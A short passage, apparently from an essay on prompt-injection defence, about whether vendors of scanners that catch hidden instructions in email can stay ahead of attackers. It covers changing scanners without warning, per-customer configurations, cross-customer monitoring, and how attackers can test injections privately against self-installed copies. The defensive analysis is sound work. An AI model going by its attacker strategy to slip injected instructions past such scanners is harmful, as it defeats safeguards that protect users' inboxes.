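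The vendor has some ways to regain the advantage of moving last. If it runs the scanners on its own servers, it can change them without warning, so the attacker has to practise again shortly before the attack. It can also give customers different configurations, so that success on the attacker's copy doesn't guarantee success on the victim's. Monitoring across customers may help too, because similar hidden instructions sent to thousands of inboxes on the same day are easier to notice than instructions sent to just one.

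Defenders mostly lose these options when customers install the product themselves. A patch protects only the customers who have installed it. The attacker can buy the new version, test attacks on it privately, and wait to strike until one works.
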